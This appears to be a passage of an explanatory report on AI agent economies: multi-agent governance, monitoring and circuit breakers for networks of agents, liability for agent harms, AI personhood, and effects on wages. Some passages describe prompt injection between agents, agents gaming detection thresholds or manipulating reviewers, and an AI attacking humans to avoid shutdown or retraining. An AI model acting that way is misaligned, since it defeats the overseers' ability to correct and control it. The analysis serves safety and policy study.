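| Reputation | Ratings on individual platforms | A portable record that a seller can't escape |
| Disputes | Contracts, arbitrators and courts | Rulings at the speed of the agents |

Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that remained in August 2026. Companies have also had little occasion to test the whole chain. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still represent the suppliers.

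### Official guidance on groups of agents

The Australian report classifies interactions between agents by how much governance the agents share. When one organisation runs both agents, it can choose the rules, inspect the logs and shut either agent down. When different organisations run them on a common platform, each organisation controls only its own agent and relies on contracts and shared systems for the rest. On the open internet, an organisation may know nothing about the other agent, and the two agents may have no common rules.

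Reid and colleagues compare the middle case to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators are involved, but the flight is routine because both follow an international framework. No such framework exists for agents on the open internet. One study they cite counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts on Moltbook. A company can filter what its own agent reads there, but it can't stop the posts or discipline whoever wrote them.

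A company may also leave the first situation without realising it. A help desk built for human customers becomes part of a larger system when customers start sending agents. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to work out which situation they are in and whether the available controls are enough.

Within a single organisation, one simple control is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. For example, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney for a conference. The assistant passes on a written request, and the booking agent guesses the missing details and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

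The report is not government policy and makes no policy recommendations. When the researchers consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents to one another, so much of the report's account of what can go wrong comes from simulations and from agents meeting on public sites.

Official guidance elsewhere mostly covers individual agents. Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The United States, Australia and other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* the same year. Reid and colleagues recommend both as guidance on single agents, and present their own report as an analysis of what happens when agents interact.

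### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The rules described so far mainly protect buyers, sellers and the wider economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives another reason for them. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents, which it calls patchwork AGI.

Its example is a financial report. One agent plans the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. No agent could produce the report alone. If a network could combine skills this way across enough kinds of work, it would have general ability even if none of its members did. It might hire people for tasks it couldn't do, while the agents set the goals.

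Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet the demand. Standard protocols then let those agents find one another easily.

The danger is that a network of agents may become more capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Its abilities could grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks to existing agents.

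The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, teams did far better than a single agent at financial analysis but far worse at crafting in Minecraft. Other groups of agents often failed to pool what their members knew. Tomašev and colleagues started from the weakness of single agents, noting in 2025 that most models could not handle software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. In May 2026, METR, which made that measurement, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more. If single agents keep improving this fast, one may reach general ability before any network does. The argument about cost would still hold, because people would have reason to use cheaper agents for most work.

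In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), also at Google, agree that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. They compare this to the evolution of multicellular life and human culture, in which new abilities came from groups. The comparison illustrates the idea, but it doesn't show that present agents are close to forming such a group.

#### Detection, containment and accountability

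*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. A Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), summarises them as detection, containment and accountability.

Monitors would look for groups of agents that can solve problems none of their members could solve alone. They would track the hardest tasks that groups complete, sudden improvements, and clusters of agents that stay together and exchange large amounts of data. There may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally capable, so Tomašev and colleagues want to follow trends as well as set thresholds. They also recommend keeping the exact triggers secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold.

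Containment relies on circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when something unusual happens. A mild response would raise the cost of each transaction, and the most severe would pause all but essential activity. Small charges could also apply all the time. In Anthropic's overloaded queue, agents sent up to 30 requests a second. At a hundredth of a penny per request, that would cost £10.80 an hour, while an agent that sent one request a minute would pay less than a penny an hour. Tomašev and colleagues also want to divide the market into sections, so that an agent running code could not directly contact one holding private data.

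Accountability depends on insurance as well as the identities, records and bonds already described. An insurer could charge more to cover a risky agent, or refuse to cover it and so keep it out of any market that required insurance.

#### The limits

The clearest problem with containment is that agents create value by affecting the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also let harm out. Requiring a person to approve important actions would help only partly, since a capable group of agents could send more requests than people can review, or manipulate the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The Russian report adds that identifiers can be copied or forged, that monitoring every interaction may cost too much, and that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with general intelligence.

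Safety certificates can't fully solve this problem either. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no procedure can always predict whether an agent will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. Such a procedure does exist for agents with limited memory and running time, but it can take too long to be practical. They also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. These results rule out a perfect test but don't show how often a practical one would fail.

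Several imperfect safeguards can together give good protection if they fail for different reasons. But automated monitors, AI judges and the agents they supervise may all run on the same few models, and so may miss the same events.

### Surveillance, exclusion and power over the registers

A system that can trace every harmful purchase to the agent's owner can also trace harmless ones, and a complete record of what a household's agent buys could reveal an illness, a debt or a plan to move house. Zero-knowledge proofs would let agents disclose less, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest using them to stop observers from linking one transaction to the next. But hiding these links would also make it harder to build reputations, which depend on an agent's past transactions, and to detect cartels, which investigators look for by studying who trades with whom.

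*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to identify an agent's owner without registering every agent or making it show its identity all the time. An authority dealing with a suspicious agent gives it text containing a hidden marker, known as a canary. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the marker and find the account responsible. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. Other markers rely on meaning instead of exact words, so they survive paraphrasing, and an agent that filters them out does its own task less well. The method exposes far less about ordinary users than a universal register would, but it requires suppliers to keep records and cooperate, and when an owner runs an open model on a private computer, there is no supplier to ask.

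Small firms could find the rules harder to afford than large ones. If certification, insurance and auditing cost £20,000 a year, a firm that makes 200 sales a year pays £100 per sale, while one that makes 200,000 pays 10p. Requiring bonds also favours firms with spare cash, and relying on reputation favours established ones. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to take a firm's size into account. But having no safety rules could also harm careful firms, because checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers who can't see the difference may choose the cheaper one.

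Whoever runs the registers would have considerable power. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues say that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. A company whose agents lost their registration could then no longer trade through them. A government could use that power against critics, or a large company against its rivals. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people or a network of agents might capture the system and use its safeguards as weapons.

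Decentralised identifiers would reduce this danger because no central authority controls them, but this also makes it harder to remove a fraudster. Another option in *Distributional AGI Safety* is for governments to license private auditors and insurers, which would compete to check agents. No single organisation could then exclude a firm, although auditors that compete for customers may be tempted to be lenient.

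When the triggers for freezing agents are secret, a company will find a freeze harder to challenge, because it can't easily show that it didn't break a rule it doesn't know. An independent body could inspect the triggers in confidence and hear appeals, but the company would still have to trust that body.

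## Who answers for an agent, and should an agent own anything?

A register can show whose agent caused a loss, but a court still has to decide whether that person must pay for it. That decision is hardest when one agent hires another, because the victim may never have dealt with anyone in the chain.

### A flood in the flat below

Suppose the household with the ruined kitchen floor lives in Berlin. Its agent, an assistant the householder subscribes to, finds a drying firm on an online marketplace. The firm's own agent runs the dryers and can operate the building's water valves. The household's agent asks it to open valve 2 to drain a pipe. The firm's agent numbers the valves differently and opens the wrong one, and water ruins €8,000 worth of furniture in the flat below.

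The agents can't pay, because they own nothing. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes AI systems under current US law as their creators' property, with neither rights nor duties. German law doesn't recognise them as persons either. The neighbour must therefore claim against the householder, the supplier of her assistant, the drying firm, the developer of the firm's agent or the marketplace.

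If the deal binds the householder at all, the law treats it as a contract between her and the drying firm, not between the two agents. That contract lets her claim against the firm for bad work. Her subscription may also give her a claim against the assistant's supplier, up to whatever limit its terms set. The neighbour is not a party to either contract, so he will usually have to rely on other parts of the law.

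Agency law covers what people do through representatives. As Hadfield and Koh explain, a principal (the person represented) is normally liable only for acts within the authority the representative had or appeared to have. If the householder wrote "get the floor dry for under €500", her assistant could probably hire the firm, but its authority to give orders about the building's valves is less clear. The more general the instruction, the harder it is to tell what it authorises. These rules also assume a human representative, so a court might treat the assistant as the householder's tool. And even if the contract binds her, she may not have to pay for the firm's mistakes, because clients usually aren't liable for harm done by the independent firms they hire, whereas employers commonly are for harm their employees do at work.

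In a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the flood. His strongest claim is against the drying firm, especially if it never tested how its agent handled orders from other companies' agents. But Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or avoid. The firm can argue that it could not foresee how its agent would read the message, and the developer that it could not foresee every message. If everyone took reasonable care, the neighbour bears the loss.

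### Europe's new product rules

Under product liability, the neighbour has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused his loss, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, extends this kind of liability to software. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance notes that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and the law firm Reed Smith says companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

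The neighbour could therefore claim against the developer of the drying firm's agent. The firm only used the agent to provide a service, so it probably isn't a manufacturer. It could count as one if it had substantially altered the agent, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data might be such a change. The neighbour might also have a claim against the marketplace. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem* says that under the German bill, a marketplace can be liable in some circumstances if it presents itself as the provider of the product.

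Each agent in this case may have worked as its developer intended, with the mistake arising only when they interacted. The German bill partly allows for this by requiring courts, when judging whether a product is defective, to consider how it can foreseeably interact with other products that people typically use with it. The neighbour could argue that an agent built to take orders from other companies' agents should confirm a valve number before it opens anything. But the developer of the firm's agent could reply that the household's agent should have described the valve properly, and the court would have to choose between these arguments.

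The evidence is also scattered, since each company holds its own logs. In Germany, once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament extended disclosure to third parties before it passed the act. A court could therefore ask the assistant's supplier for its logs even if the neighbour had sued only the other developer. But a third party can withhold trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption against anyone.

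Under the new rules, only people, not companies, can claim, and only for a narrow range of losses. The European Parliament describes a closed list of damage that includes injury and damage to property. The table applies the rules to several mishaps, assuming that a defect caused each one.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the new rules? |
|---|---|
| Water ruins the neighbour's furniture | Yes |
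| The neighbour slips on wet stairs and breaks a wrist | Yes |
| Water ruins a bakery's oven on the ground floor | No, because the oven serves only for work |
| The firm's agent cancels the neighbour's holiday by mistake | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A language model gives someone bad career advice | No, for the same reason |

This is a large gap for agents that buy, book or negotiate, because their mistakes usually lose people money without causing physical damage. Victims can still bring other claims under national law, but in many countries purely financial losses are hard to recover without a contract.

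Some physical damage also falls outside the rules. The German Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) notes an exemption for open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business. The old law still covers an agent that reached the market before the starting date, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Germany, unlike Finland, also lets manufacturers defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI agents, whose behaviour developers often can't predict.

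Every member state had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October.

In the United States, this kind of liability is mostly a matter of state law. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame another company, so the law would not settle which company in the chain should pay the neighbour. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, so a court there could not make the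 agent itself the defendant.

### A duty to register

Hadfield and Koh place these gaps in a longer history. People in a village where everyone knew everyone else could trade without official identities, which developed with larger states and cities. In the fourth century BC, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects to tax and conscript them. In ancient Athens, a man had to be registered as a citizen in his father's village unit to own land or go to court over a contract. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to deal with them.

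AI agents have no such system. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. The neighbour would then know whom to sue, and the householder could not escape liability by arguing that her agent had exceeded its instructions. But she would have to pay for behaviour that she could neither predict nor prevent. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect that agents will need new rules on liability and authority, and note that these would affect how developers build agents.

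A duty to register also needs a penalty. Courts could refuse to enforce contracts made by unregistered agents, which would give the other party a reason to check the register first. This would not protect victims who never made a contract, such as the neighbour, so for them the law would have to fine unregistered owners or require insurance at registration.

It is also unclear what counts as one agent when a firm can run fifty copies in the morning and one in the evening. Registering the firm once would establish who pays. But customers also want to know how an agent has behaved, and a record based on one model may be a poor guide after the firm switches to another.

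Longer records are not always better, either. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever. Economic models suggest that records support cooperation, because future partners can avoid an agent that cheated. But they also suggest that customers may concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable records, even when newer ones are just as good. If agents could sell their records, a dishonest agent might buy a good one.

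Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing agents for risky work, much as doctors and lawyers are licensed. An agent might need special training before it could give legal advice or manage a power grid, and might be allowed to trade only on approved platforms. They leave open whether governments or private bodies should issue the licences. To judge an advanced model, a regulator may need the training data and methods, which trade secret law protects, whereas it can test a finished car without knowing how the factory works. Training the model again would be too expensive for a government or university. Hadfield and Koh add that governments can't easily specify what companies must reveal, because they don't yet know whether or how to regulate these models.

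### An agent with its own bank account

The other option Hadfield and Koh consider is legal personhood. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, like a company. It would need to control assets that a court could seize, since a judgment against an agent with nothing is worthless.

Critics fear that owners would make agents legal persons to escape liability. If the drying firm gave its agent €1,000 and made it a legal person, the neighbour might recover only €1,000 of his €8,000. The firm could regularly withdraw the agent's profits and replace the agent after the lawsuit. Companies already create this problem, because shareholders can usually lose only what they have invested. The law limits the abuse by requiring insurance for some activities and sometimes letting creditors pursue a company's owners. It could do the same for agents. But if the firm had to insure its agent for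 all the damage it might cause, the neighbour would gain little from the agent also being a legal person.

Companies can own property, sign contracts and go to court, which shows that the law can give rights and duties to something without a mind. But a company acts through people. Its directors can go to prison for fraud, and its shareholders can replace them. An agent that owned itself would have no directors or shareholders. Self-ownership is also unnecessary for many commercial purposes, since a founder can already form a company and let an agent manage its account while human directors remain responsible.

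The case for personhood is stronger when an agent has no owner, for example because the owner has died or disappeared while the agent continues to trade and pay for its own compute. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) compares such an agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can often sue the ship itself, and a court can hold and sell it when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds.

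Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of obligations that lawmakers can separate. It includes an agent's obligations to society and its rights, which are society's obligations to it. The ownerless trader needs only obligations to society. An AI that a community regards as an elder might need rights, much as some countries have given rivers legal protection. On this view, legislators can ask which duties and powers would solve a particular problem without deciding whether AI systems are "really" persons.

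The law could therefore let people sue an agent without letting it vote or keep its profits. But the comparison with ships has a practical weakness, because a court can sell a ship even when its owner has no other assets, whereas an agent might copy itself to another country or move its money before the court acted, and its software might be worth almost nothing.

### Would rights give AI a reason to keep the peace?

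Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights for a different reason. They consider future systems that are about as capable as people, can predict what others will do, and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, a company that owned such a system could switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first, and people who understood this would have a reason to strike before it did.

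Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players. An attack means permanently defeating the other side, and for humans it includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control. Each cell of the table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
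| The AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 if it attacks and 3,000 if it keeps the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both kept the peace.

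Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but treat it somewhat better. The AI will obey only if this leaves it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. Humans also lose whatever the AI gains, so it would have reason to doubt their promise.

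Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, the AI might design a vaccine in return for compute. Salib and Goldstein suppose that every such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking at the start. An attack would also end the trade.

For this to work, AI systems would need the right to make contracts that courts enforce, to own what they receive, and to sue people who damage them or their property. A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a treaty in which both sides simply promised not to attack would fail, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

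#### How much trust does trade require?

Salib and Goldstein overstate their result when they describe cooperation as the dominant strategy once the AI has these rights. A side that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack and peaceful trade are both stable outcomes.

A simple extension shows how much trust is needed. Let *V* be what each side would gain from trading throughout, and *p* the probability that the other side trades and does not attack at once. Trading is worth *pV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is therefore better if:

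p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

When *V* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. When *V* is 6,000, it has to be more than 50% sure, and when *V* is 10,000, more than about 17%. Trade can therefore support peace without complete trust, but only if it is worth a good deal more than an attack. The law might help the two sides trust each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it could act as a focal point, an obvious choice that each side expects the other to make.

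The result also depends on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight people give to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace is the better choice. This is true only if the discount is small. With δ as the weight on the next round, as in the pricing game, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough.

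Ordinary interest rates would easily meet this condition if the two sides traded every day. But δ must also reflect the chance that trade will end. With daily trade, a risk of this of about 20% a year would be enough to make attacking more attractive, and developers often replace their models within a year. The payoffs are only illustrative. If each exchange were worth 30 instead of 3, the condition would be much easier to meet. Nobody knows how the gains from trade would compare with those from a successful attack.

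#### What else the argument needs

People must also have something to sell. An AI might first buy resources from them, but for trade to continue it would need their work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work better, because people don't use up AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were scarce instead, the AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark", because feeding them would use the resource it needed most.

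The model treats humanity as one player, but a single company may decide whether to honour an AI's contracts. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company keeps the benefit of switching off an AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company may therefore break a promise that humanity would want it to keep. This strengthens the case for courts that can hold the company to its contract, but it also means the AI can't assume the company will act in humanity's interest.

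Salib and Goldstein cite research on human conflict as evidence that trade reduces violence. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces violence among people, but they are much weaker evidence about AI, because people need food, have families and can't copy themselves.

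The argument also doesn't apply to every AI. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems weak enough for people to control, and they accept that a very powerful system might need nothing from humans and have little to fear from them. They would deny systems between these extremes any right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities without oversight, because either could quickly upset the balance. They also oppose broad privacy rights, since people need to know how capable these systems are.

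None of this depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein argue that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, whereas everyone can observe how an AI behaves. They would give contract rights to a system that felt nothing, provided it responded to incentives. They expect the same rights to benefit AI systems that do have feelings. However, their argument gives no reason to protect an AI that could suffer but was too weak to threaten anyone. Protecting it would require a moral argument, along with evidence that it could suffer.

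### Wealth and political power

Opponents of property rights for AI also fear what agents might do with their wealth. An agent doesn't retire, and if it can pay for its compute, it may never have to spend its savings or leave them to heirs. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, €1,000 grows to about €131,500 in a century. The agent could buy companies and land with the money, and might eventually own things that people can't easily do without.

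Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can make enforceable contracts in the United States, although the law denies them some or all political rights. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights. But even without the vote, a wealthy agent could influence politics by paying lobbyists, buying newspapers or threatening to move its business elsewhere, as companies sometimes do.

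Lawmakers could tax agents heavily, limit what they own or ban them from political spending. The ban need not affect ordinary trade, but a tax or a limit on wealth is harder to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's argument, because it reduces what an AI can gain by keeping the peace. In the trading game, if a tax lowered *V* from 10,000 to 6,000, the AI would have to be more than 50% sure of peace to choose trade, up from 17%.

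## What would happen to human work and income?

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer hires an accountant who is slower than she is at accounting, because her own time is worth more elsewhere. The same reasoning suggests that people will always have some useful work, but it doesn't show how much that work will pay.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

Suppose an insurer has claims to check and customers to call. In an hour, an agent can check 40 claims or make eight calls, while a person can check 10 claims or make four calls. The agent is faster at both. But in the time it takes to make one call, the agent could check five claims and the person only two and a half. If the insurer has one agent and one person for an hour and needs four calls, it gets 40 claims checked when the person makes the calls and 30 when the agent makes them. The person has a comparative advantage in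 making calls, which means that each call takes them away from less other work than it would the agent.

This argument treats the agent's time as scarce. Suppose instead that the insurer can rent as many agents as it likes for $2 an hour each. A person takes four hours to check the claims an agent checks in one, so an hour of the person's checking saves the insurer only 50 cents. If the person asks for more, the insurer can rent another agent. An hour of telephoning replaces half an hour of an agent's time and is worth up to $1. The person should still make the calls, but for no more than $1 an hour. In general:

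highest lasting wage = price of an agent-hour × agent-hours that replace one hour of human work

| Work | Agent-hours that replace one human hour | Highest wage if an agent costs $2 an hour | If it costs $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 0.25 | $0.50 | $2 |
| Telephoning customers | 0.5 | $1 | $4 |
| Inspecting a flooded cellar | 15 | $30 | $120 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the limit depends on the kind of work. People would move from checking claims to inspecting cellars if they could, although this would lower the pay for inspecting cellars. A minimum wage of $10 would not raise anyone's pay for checking claims, because the insurer would use agents instead.

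The limit also depends on the price of compute, which may not fall. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although better chips now exist. As models improve, the same chip can do more valuable work in an hour. Higher chip rents make agents more expensive, which raises the limit on wages.

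### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of valuable work with compute, which is his definition of AGI, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work, the amount completed is:

human hours + compute used / α

Here α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. It may be very large for some tasks, but it is always finite.

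Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps the work of judges and academic economists as examples.

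In the long run, compute does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose only people delivered goods. As compute grew, factories would produce more and more, and the goods would pile up for lack of drivers. Each extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for deliveries, however much compute that took. This might never happen with handmade pottery, because an economy can grow while the number of handmade bowls stays the same. People might therefore go on doing all of that work.

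Neither group's pay can keep rising with the economy. If one more unit of compute adds *A* to output, a worker in bottleneck work whose hour replaces α units earns *A* × α an hour. Potters earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise someone would make the bowls that way.

The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, therefore shrinks. Let *C* be the compute that would replace all human work and *Q* the compute the economy actually has. Then:

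labour share ≤ C / (Q + C)

If *C* and *Q* are both 100, workers can receive at most half of all income. If *Q* grows to 900, their maximum share falls to a tenth, and at 9,900 it falls to a hundredth. This can happen without any fall in wages, because the rest of the economy has grown.

Restrepo suggests how far this could go by comparing the computing power of human brains with a long-run estimate for machines of 10⁵⁴ operations a second. His lowest figure for a brain is 10¹⁵, or about 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion people. His figure for the world's computers, from a 2023 estimate, is 10²¹, so computing power would have to grow about 8,000-fold from that level to match all those brains. The comparison is loose, since an agent can check a claim without imitating a brain.

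#### Could everyone's wages fall?

Restrepo argues that total wages could not fall below those in an economy without AGI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before and earn more. The 50-cent limit applies to one kind of work. If wages fell that low across the economy, people would go back to making things for one another.

Restrepo's argument covers workers as a group, so some could still lose heavily. He compares wages with those in an economy with no compute at all, which doesn't guarantee that they stay above today's. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and if data centres could pay more for both, the zone might produce much less than before. Restrepo replies that AGI could also increase the supply of energy and usable land, and that income from all sources other than compute would still rise. But a worker who owns no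 land would not share in higher rents.

How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually as they can afford it, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but methods for automating some work are missing, firms adopt each method as soon as it works. People whose work can't yet be automated may then earn very high wages, until a new method suddenly lowers their pay to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

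#### Which assumptions matter most?

Restrepo's most important assumption is that compute can replace every kind of work. If even one kind of work essential to growth could not be automated, it would become more valuable as the economy grew, and labour's share of income need not vanish. Restrepo assumes that computers can control the machines needed for physical work, and that compute can also replace work that depends on social interaction. He accepts that a therapist's human touch has value, but thinks a system with enough compute could offer something patients would prefer.

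The labour share also tends to zero only if compute grows without limit, and it would stop falling if compute stopped growing. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute each receive what they add to output, but a few companies that controlled most compute might charge more.

The forecast of flat wages depends on leaving out scientific progress. In an extended version of the model, compute is also used for research, and better technology makes every input more productive. If compute grows by 20% a year and doubling research effort improves technology by about 40%, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would then rise by 10% a year, while labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

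### Why doesn't one firm do everything?

Restrepo's model gives the same result whether one firm or a thousand do the work. But in 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could trade directly, and why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A common answer is that a larger firm can divide work more finely, but its staff spend more time in meetings, lose information between them, and pursue their own goals.

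Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a model around this trade-off. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Better competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Better coordination increases the size at which a firm works best. With their numbers, where *c* is the average coordination of a firm's members:

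best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination value of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. It rises to about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so the limit that keeps human firms small disappears.

#### Teams of people before AI

One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm needs both skills, and being weak at either holds it back. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5. Testing individuals separately would miss this advantage. It would also rank the coordinators last, because they score 1 at both tasks, even though they make everyone around them more productive.

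Without AI, the best arrangement is two firms of seven people. Coders and writers each earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41, where 1 is the cost of running one AI agent. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets 0.25.

#### Four scenarios

Firms can then rent any number of identical AI agents. The firms sell in a large market, where they can sell any amount at a steady price, and a small one, where demand is soon met.

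| Scenario | What the AI can do | Pay and employment | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Match the average person at tasks and coordination | Coders and writers 2.90, coordinators 1.30; all employed | AI firms of about seven copies, alongside firms that employ people |
| Supercompetent AI | Beat everyone at both tasks, with unchanged coordination | Coders and writers 0.39, coordinators 0.48 | AI firms still about seven copies |
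| Supercooperative AI | Coordinate above the threshold of 1, with modest task skills | All coders and writers employed; some coordinators out of work | One giant AI firm in the large market; human and mixed firms in the small one |
| Superintelligence | Both | Coders and writers employed in the small market; coordinators out of work | One giant AI firm in the large market |

With minimal AGI, wages fall, but nobody loses a job. Human teams still outperform the AI because their members' skills complement one another. However, cheap AI production lowers the price of what the teams sell. Because those goods are cheaper, workers' pay buys more of them than the fall in wages alone would indicate.

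When the AI becomes supercompetent, coordinators overtake specialists. Coordinators are better at coordination than the AI, and this advantage is worth more when the agents they work with are highly skilled. The advantage disappears once the AI can coordinate itself. AI progress can therefore raise or lower the value of the same human skill, depending on which AI abilities improve.

Imas and colleagues emphasise that these are model results, not forecasts. The superintelligence scenario also covers only systems just past the threshold, so it doesn't show that coders and writers would keep their jobs as AI improved further.

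#### Is the giant firm a monopoly?

In this model, the giant firm supplies almost the whole market but makes no excess profit, because the constant threat of replacement by a rival keeps its price down to its costs. A real monopolist might have the best AI model, the data centres or long contracts with customers, which a newcomer could not match quickly. The monopolist could then raise prices, and the gains from its size would go to its owners instead of its customers.

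Imas and colleagues mention that regulation, competition between AI suppliers or limited capacity might also keep the firm from growing so large. They assume that the rent for an agent stays the same however many a firm uses, but a company seeking most of the world's compute would drive up the price of compute. Even in the model, the giant firm can later need fewer agents, because each agent becomes more productive and buyers want only a limited amount of what the firm sells.

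#### Slow and sudden job losses

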